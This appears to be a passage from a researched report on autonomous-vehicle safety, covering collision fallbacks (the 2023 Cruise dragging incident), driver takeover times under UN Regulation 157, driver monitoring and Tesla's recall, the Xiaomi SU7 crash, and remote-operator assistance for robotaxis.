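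The researchers also examined 30 runs that failed despite the predictive monitor. The fallback activated in all 30, and 24 involved a breach of basic driving safety, such as getting too close to another vehicle. Detection was late or absent in nine. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining failures come mainly from the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic, which was present in 21 of them.

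The fallback activated in all 30 failed runs, but this is weak evidence by itself because it activated more than five times in an average run and must have activated in many successful runs too. The 21 failures without a detection problem support the conclusion better. However, the faults were in the car's commands, not its perception, and the fallback was simple. The study therefore shows that a trip can fail despite timely detection, but not how often this happens after a perception error.

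### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi detected a collision, stopped, and then carried out a fallback that worsened a pedestrian's injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman combined their findings into a single timeline.

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi, with no one on board, and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

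| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; it has accelerated to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan suggest a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
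| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.41 | Its collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a restricted driving mode |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

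The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Quinn Emanuel stressed that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman calls this narrowly true but argues that a robotaxi must cope with other people's mistakes. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the second impact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Some Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track her through such an event, but Exponent thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

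The Cruise robotaxi braked because something was in the road ahead, and its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person. The fallback was sensible but late. Cruise later described the braking as aggressive in its recall notice, though the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact.

### Why stopping needs its own perception

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), its software responded to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or making it pull over, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In the collision that led to the recall, the software misclassified the impact as one on the side of the car and made the car pull over.

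The software based that judgement on the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. But by then it was detecting the pedestrian only intermittently, and the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar. The software therefore had to choose a fallback using the same data that had failed. Sinha and colleagues' planner prevents this by restricting the fallback to measurements that remain reliable without the suspect perception.

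A second error set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, where its pull-over routine was meant to take it, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge. The software therefore looked for another place to stop, according to the technical findings in Quinn Emanuel's *Report To the Boards of Directors* (2024). With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite misreading the impact.

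A side camera also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and did not classify or track them. About two seconds after the car moved off, a front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the motion. The wheel slip eventually made the car stop, but the software treated the slip as a problem with the car's movement and never identified the person underneath. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

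Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense. The components ran as designed, but the design could not handle the situation. A stopping routine that moves the car again needs to check at least four things: whether a person nearby has recently disappeared from tracking, whether the space around and under the car is clear, whether the wheels are meeting unexpected resistance, and whether the car is already in an acceptable place. If any of the first three is uncertain, holding still is usually better, because blocking a lane is much less harmful than dragging someone.

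Koopman argues that the Cruise robotaxi should at least have needed approval from the company's remote staff before moving. The car waited only a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected when it was already pulling over. If approval is required, a car may block traffic while it waits for an answer. Staying still can also be harmful, as when the robotaxi made its final stop with one of its tyres on the pedestrian's leg.

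### What Cruise changed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet. In November it recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems and issued an update that it said would have kept the car stationary after the impact. It installed the update in its supervised test cars first and promised to update the driverless fleet before restarting service.

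Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the old software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At 100 miles per car per day, 950 cars would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise based the estimate on past driving data and simulations, but the filing does not include the calculation, and the tenfold range shows how uncertain the estimate was.

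The remedy changed only how the car chooses what to do after a collision, and did not address the late braking, the lost tracking or the faulty map label. NHTSA was investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians in the road, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

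## Handing control to a driver

A car with someone in the driving seat can also hand control to that person as a fallback. A Level 2 driver should be supervising when that happens, while a Level 3 driver may be looking away until the car issues a takeover request.

Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who has to notice the failure. A Level 2 driver is both the runtime monitor and the fallback, and can catch a silent failure by looking through the windscreen. A Level 3 car can only request help with a problem it has detected. If it misses a stopped truck, it issues no request, and the driver may be reading instead of watching the road. A Level 3 car therefore needs better monitors than a Level 2 car, even if both drive equally well.

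### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres a second (67 mph) while the driver reads on her tablet, and it issues a takeover request for roadworks ahead. She has to notice the alert, look up, put down the tablet and take hold of the wheel. She also has to work out what is wrong, check the lanes beside her and choose between braking and steering.

Some steps of a takeover overlap, and a driver's hands may reach the wheel before she understands the scene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from a side task to the wheel than to notice and process the alert.

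The car covers a lot of road in the meantime. From 30 metres a second, braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres:

| Time from request to full braking | Distance before braking | Distance to a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 135 m |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 225 m |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 375 m |

A car that detects a blocked lane 150 metres ahead can thus rely on a driver who brakes within two seconds, but not on one who needs five, because she would reach the obstacle just as she pressed the brake.

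### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

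The researchers also compared conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing one study with another:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
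| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took an average of 19.8 seconds. Taking longer is not necessarily bad, because drivers may use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should not aim for the shortest possible takeover time. They recommend giving drivers more time, for instance with sensors that detect problems further ahead.

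How quickly drivers take over also depends on the kind of side task they are doing. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies these tasks as visual, auditory, manual or mental. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, visual tasks and handheld devices slowed drivers, while listening and demanding mental tasks had no significant effect. Watching a film on a fixed screen therefore probably delays drivers less than watching it on a phone. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70.

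The mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for a safety limit because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. The standard deviation describes variation among the 520 averages, not among individual drivers. If individual takeover times had the same mean and standard deviation and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would take more than 7.7 seconds and about one in 500 would take more than ten. With thousands of takeover requests a day, a carmaker would have to expect several takeovers of more than ten seconds daily.

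The experiments also differ from real journeys. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most tested the same people more than once, which makes people respond faster, and the averages left out people who never responded. But drivers in a simulator are in no danger and may feel less need to hurry. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and that ten seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time from their own data, which is sensible because the data show little about the slowest responses.

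### Why the first action is not enough

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, which these experiments commonly define as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. A driver can make either of these small movements before knowing what is ahead.

Suppose the blocked lane is 160 metres ahead of the driver with the tablet. If she starts braking after 2.7 seconds and immediately brakes at 6 m/s², she stops after 156 metres. If she starts at the same moment but brakes at only 2 m/s² for two seconds while she takes in the scene, then at 6 m/s², she needs 193 metres. She then reaches the obstacle at 20 metres a second (45 mph), although her takeover time is the same in both cases.

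Several studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The time to safe control therefore has to include the time the driver needs to understand the situation and steady the car. Researchers can measure this better with the smallest gap to other vehicles or the strongest braking and steering forces than with response time alone.

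### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car without the driver's input but can hand control back. Drivers can use them at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

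For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

At 30 metres a second, and without slowing down while it waits, a car could go through these stages:

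| Time after the request | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Visual alert with sound or vibration; entertainment on the car's screens stops |
| 4 s at the latest | 120 m | The alert becomes stronger and must include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | 300 m | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins |
| 17.5 s | 413 m | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The car normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s² in this manoeuvre, with its hazard lights on. It must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach such a place, for instance the hard shoulder. After stopping, the car may not move again without input from the driver, and a similar rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian.

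The regulation requires the system to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates. The system is therefore responsible for avoiding an obstacle five seconds ahead, even though the driver has ten seconds to take over. At 30 metres a second, that obstacle is 150 metres away, and stopping in that distance takes braking of only 3 m/s². The driver's main job is to take over when the system cannot continue the trip.

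This arrangement works only if the car can still perceive the road while it waits for the driver. The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but losing a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. After an ordinary sensor failure, the car may have to drive for another ten seconds with its remaining sensors, so it needs some of the redundancy that a driverless car needs.

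The car also has to check that the driver is able to respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and it issues a takeover request if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, travelling more than 1.6 kilometres at 30 metres a second.

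To switch the system off during a takeover request, the driver must hold the wheel. The driver must also steer, brake or accelerate, or the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. This check reduces the risk that a driver grabs the wheel without looking up, but it cannot show whether the driver has understood the scene.

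These rules belong to the regulation's 01 series of amendments, which took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) lists four later supplements, the last adopted in June 2025. None of their summaries mentions a change to the takeover times. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

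In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on each manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules. Driver takeovers in those systems would then depend on the new regulation's fallback requirements.

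### Why people watch reliable automation badly

A Level 2 driver should need less time to take over than a Level 3 driver, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already. The average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' data were 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. But participants in an experiment expect something to happen within the hour, while a Level 2 driver on the road may have to watch for weeks before the car makes a dangerous mistake.

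The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. These include watching the automation, which people do badly, and taking over when it fails. The operator then faces an unusual problem that requires more skill than normal operation, but has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand.

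Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people can keep watching for occasional events. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. After about half an hour, they missed more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it occurs even when people are trying to pay attention.

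A separate problem is complacency, in which a person checks a machine less often because it is usually right. In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers carry out several simulated flight tasks at once, one of which was automated. The volunteers caught fewer of the automation's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They caught most of the failures when monitoring was their only task. A driver using a phone, like the Uber operator in Tempe, is in the same position as the volunteers with several tasks, who missed more failures.

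Complacency can cancel out much of the benefit of better automation. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year in a car that makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles. If the driver misses 1% of these mistakes, one a year goes uncorrected. Now suppose a better car makes only one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention and misses half of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every two years. The car is 100 times more reliable, but the car and driver together are only twice as safe. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly real drivers' attention declines as their cars improve.

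Level 3 avoids the vigilance problem by letting the driver look away, but it doesn't prevent the loss of practice. A driver who rarely drives by hand may have to take over in heavy rain or at a confusing roadworks site because the system cannot handle those conditions.

### How cars monitor drivers

Many Level 2 cars monitor drivers to keep them attentive. The older method measures the small forces that hands exert on the steering wheel. This is cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Newer cars have a camera that faces the driver, often with infrared light so that it works in the dark. Software finds the face, estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. If the driver does not look back in time, the car issues an increasingly insistent alert and may eventually slow down.

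The timer involves the same compromise as any alarm threshold. A short limit annoys drivers with frequent false alerts, such as when they check a mirror. A long limit leaves more time for something to go wrong, since a car at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres while its driver looks away for five seconds. The camera software is also a perception module, and sunglasses or a hand in front of the face can make it fail. Even when it works, it measures where drivers are looking, not whether they are thinking about the road.

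The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates these safeguards. To be rated good, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, and give visual and audible warnings when their attention is not on the road, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. Of the 14 systems in the first ratings, in 2024, none was good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to Autobody News' *IIHS ratings expose driving automation flaws*.

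The poor results were not due to a lack of technology. In every category at least one system performed well, and some of the others may need only a software update, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. However, the ratings are based on a car's features, not its crash record, so they do not show how many crashes a better rating prevents.

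There is little direct evidence of a benefit. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* notes that two IIHS studies found drivers did not always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders. It also reports a survey about cars that let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Owners of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Letting drivers share the steering may well keep them more involved, but the survey did not measure how they actually drove, and cautious drivers may already prefer such cars.

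Level 2 systems have no clear safety benefit to offset the risk of inattention. Research by IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute found that they did not significantly improve safety beyond ordinary crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Partial automated driving systems do not improve vehicle safety, IIHS says*. This suggests that the systems rarely help, or that drivers paying less attention at other times offsets the benefit, but it does not show that the systems cause more crashes.

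### Tesla's 2023 recall

The largest attempt to improve driver monitoring after cars were sold involved Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes an investigation that covered crashes, driver behaviour and tests of the cars. After discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 for all its models with Autopilot. It conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and changed them with an over-the-air software update.

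In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate. The agency had learned of at least 20 crashes in updated cars. It also tested the update with the cabin camera covered and could not find a difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). With the camera covered, a car must rely on other signs, such as force on the steering wheel. The test suggests that the update did not make those checks stricter, but it did not measure how well the update worked when the camera had a clear view of the driver.

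Auto Dealer Today reported that owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could reverse it. This makes it a weak safeguard against misuse, since the drivers most likely to misuse the system are probably among the least likely to switch the safeguard on.

By 28 January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a workshop visit come close to this rate. But the rate doesn't show whether the update worked. The 20 crashes don't settle that either, because more than two million cars drive so many miles that some crashes would occur with any safeguard. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update.

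### Anhui, 29 March 2025

At about 10:44 p.m., a Xiaomi SU7 was driving at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its driver-assistance system, Navigate on Autopilot, turned on. The three people in the car were university students. The car was the standard version, whose assistance system relied on cameras and lacked the lidar of the more expensive models, according to Gizmochina (2025).

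Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reports that Xiaomi based its account of the crash on vehicle data it had submitted to the police. In that account, as several news outlets described it, events went as follows:

| Time | What happened |
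|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | The driver switches on the assistance system |
| Later in the drive | The car issues alerts because the driver does not seem to be holding the wheel |
| 10:44:24 p.m. | The car warns of an obstacle ahead |
| Within a second | The driver takes over |
| About three seconds later | The car hits a concrete barrier at 97 km/h (60 mph) |

The car caught fire, and all three people died. Fortune (2025) reported the alerts about the steering wheel, and KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* and Carscoops reported the timing of the last three events.

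The driver took over in less than half the average time in Zhang and colleagues' data, but this did not prevent the crash. If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h over the last three seconds, the barrier was about 120 metres away when the warning came. Braking at 6 m/s² one second after the warning would have stopped the car in about 119 metres, just short of the barrier. Braking after two seconds would have been too late. In Xiaomi's figures, the car slowed by less than 2 m/s² on average. This would fit a driver who was still working out what was ahead, although the data cannot show what the driver was thinking.

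The car could have stopped by itself within the same 120 metres if it had braked at about 4.3 m/s² from the moment of the warning, which is gentler than what Regulation 157 counts as emergency braking. These distances are rough because the published times are in whole seconds, and an error of one second changes the estimated distance to the barrier by about 30 metres. Still, a car that can detect an obstacle only four seconds ahead should start braking while it warns the driver. To give a distracted driver ten seconds at that speed, this car would have had to detect the roadworks from 320 metres away, or slow down before it reached them.

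The system was a driver-assistance feature, so the driver should already have been watching the road. The earlier alerts suggest that the driver may not have been holding the wheel, but they do not show where the driver was looking. The published timeline also comes from the manufacturer. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reported that the transport bureau in Tongling, where the crash happened, set up a task force to investigate. By July 2025, Chinese regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for driver-assistance systems, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

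## Asking a remote operator for help

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, but it can contact a person in an operations centre. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person controls the steering, braking or acceleration. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about both in February 2026 and published their replies. Only Tesla said that it allows remote driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

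A request for remote assistance, like a Level 3 takeover request, depends on the car detecting the problem first, so it offers little protection against silent failures.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses this example, and Waymo's letter to Markey adds some of the details:

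1. The software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a request. It may also send one when it could confidently continue, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
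4. The agent indicates which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The car checks the advice against its current surroundings, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

A remote agent's answer takes a few seconds on average. The car remains in control during that time, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before the agent answers. In one of the company's videos, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

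Other companies divide the work differently. A Motional car typically stops, then sends the operator a plan. The operator can approve it or replace it, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. Zoox also lets its operators hear what the car's microphones pick up. If remote advice doesn't help, Waymo and Motional can send someone to the car.

Waymo's agents do not watch a car while it drives normally, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that people do badly. But an agent first sees the scene when the request arrives and has to understand it within seconds. The rewind function helps because a single image may not show whether a truck has just stopped or has been parked for an hour.

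The car's own check of the operator's guidance works best at catching physical dangers, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. It is weaker when the operator answers a factual question, because such questions arise when the car's perception is uncertain.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

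Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall to change its software after similar incidents.

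The car responded correctly at first, but the human agent's answer made it do the wrong thing. The car's check did not prevent this, probably because nothing blocked the road and the only reason to wait was a fact the agent had just denied.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. That doubt is fair for advice of this kind. The report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and a slightly old picture would still have shown the stop arms, which were out when the car drove on. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered wrongly. Waymo assesses its agents on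 handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence that it did so here.

A car could treat an operator's answer as evidence that it weighs against its own perception. As an illustration, suppose the car's perception puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and operators answer this question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

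(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

When the chance is one in three, the car should stay where it is and ask another operator. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 2%, but only if the two operators' errors were independent. They may not be, because both operators might misread the same unclear video.

Eleven days later, remote staff were more useful after an accident in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car braking from 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child reported minor injuries. An agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). This is close to the remote approval that Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. However, according to Waymo's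 letter, its cars are designed to pull over after a collision even without an agent's confirmation.

### How accurate operators are

The company letters describe how managers check operators' work, but give no error rates. Tesla audits a random selection of requests. Motional tracks how many requests its operators complete successfully and how long they take. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry guide to good practice. The audit included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres. It covered training and procedures, so it does not show how often operators are right.

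Waymo's agents answer questions ranging from whether a car is clean to how it can get round an obstacle, so an average error rate would hide a poor record on school buses behind thousands of correct answers about dirty seats. A useful experiment would show agents recorded scenes with known answers, including rare and dangerous scenes, and measure their accuracy on each type of question. Waymo already trains its agents with replays of real events, so it could probably run this test without much new equipment.

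### Remote driving and delay

Tesla permits remote driving only after all other interventions have failed. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, this lets the company quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for its field staff or the emergency services. The car's software has to grant access, and the system also checks the connection quality and the car's condition.

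The speed limit matters because a remote driver sees the road late and the car receives the driver's commands late. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the driver reacts in one second, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car:

| Speed | Distance before the car responds | Part due to transmission delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 6.3 m | 1.8 m |
| 45 mph | 28 m | 8 m |

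A careful operator can allow for an extra 1.8 metres at 10 mph, but the extra eight metres at 45 mph could determine whether the car hits someone. Markey's report, citing a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, states that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report adds that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

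Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects to Waymo's broader claim that its cars always drive themselves in autonomous mode. He argues that a car that has to ask a person for help is not really in that mode. The dispute is partly about what "autonomous mode" means. Safety depends more on whether the car can avoid a collision without an answer, and whether it can wait for one in a safe place.

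### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the company letters with figures that companies later gave to Markey's office. Delay here means the time a signal takes to travel one way, not the time until a person answers.

| Company | Where operators work | Driving licence | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
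| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst |

Markey criticised Waymo most for its centres in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. His office argues that distance increases the risk of delays, that foreign laws may offer less data protection, and that a Philippine licence does not show that an agent knows US traffic rules. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local US rules, tests their English, checks their driving records and leaves the most complex incidents to staff in the United States.

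Delay is a weak objection to remote assistance from abroad, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds, especially if the car is standing still. Knowledge of traffic rules matters more, because operators influence whether a car obeys those rules. But the wrong answer in Austin came from an operator in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented it.

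Shifts also vary between companies. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's operators do about seven and a half hours of active work. The letters do not show whether longer shifts lead to more mistakes, but fatigue is a plausible risk in a job that consists of quick judgements.

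Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. The other companies' letters don't include these figures.

### Why no company said how often operators intervene

Senator Ed Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their cars request help and how often an operator's answer changes what the car does. None disclosed either figure. Waymo and Tesla called the information a trade secret. Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its technology, because cars resolve most of them without an answer. May Mobility said that companies count in different ways, so a comparison could mislead the public. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy.

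Markey's office considers the figures essential for judging how autonomous the cars are. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, told Wired that companies hide the figures because releasing them would show how limited the systems are. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, objects to treating remote help as a shameful secret and wants people to talk about it as a normal partnership.

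Waymo has a point about raw counts, because a cautious car that requests help at every unusual junction could be safer than one that never does. But this does not justify withholding how often human input changes the car's plan, which Markey also asked. Regulators could also address May Mobility's objection by defining a common measure, such as how many requests per 1,000 miles leave a car stationary for more than 30 seconds.

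Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This fits the company's claim that its cars have become better at avoiding such obstacles. But without the total number of interactions, the percentages don't show whether the cars need less help overall.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The number of requests matters most when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that they could go. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

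| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 p.m. | Signals start to fail; Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and tries to park or recall the cars faster |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

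Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not continue without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and others reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the remaining stops, just over 60, people had to retrieve the car.

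Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

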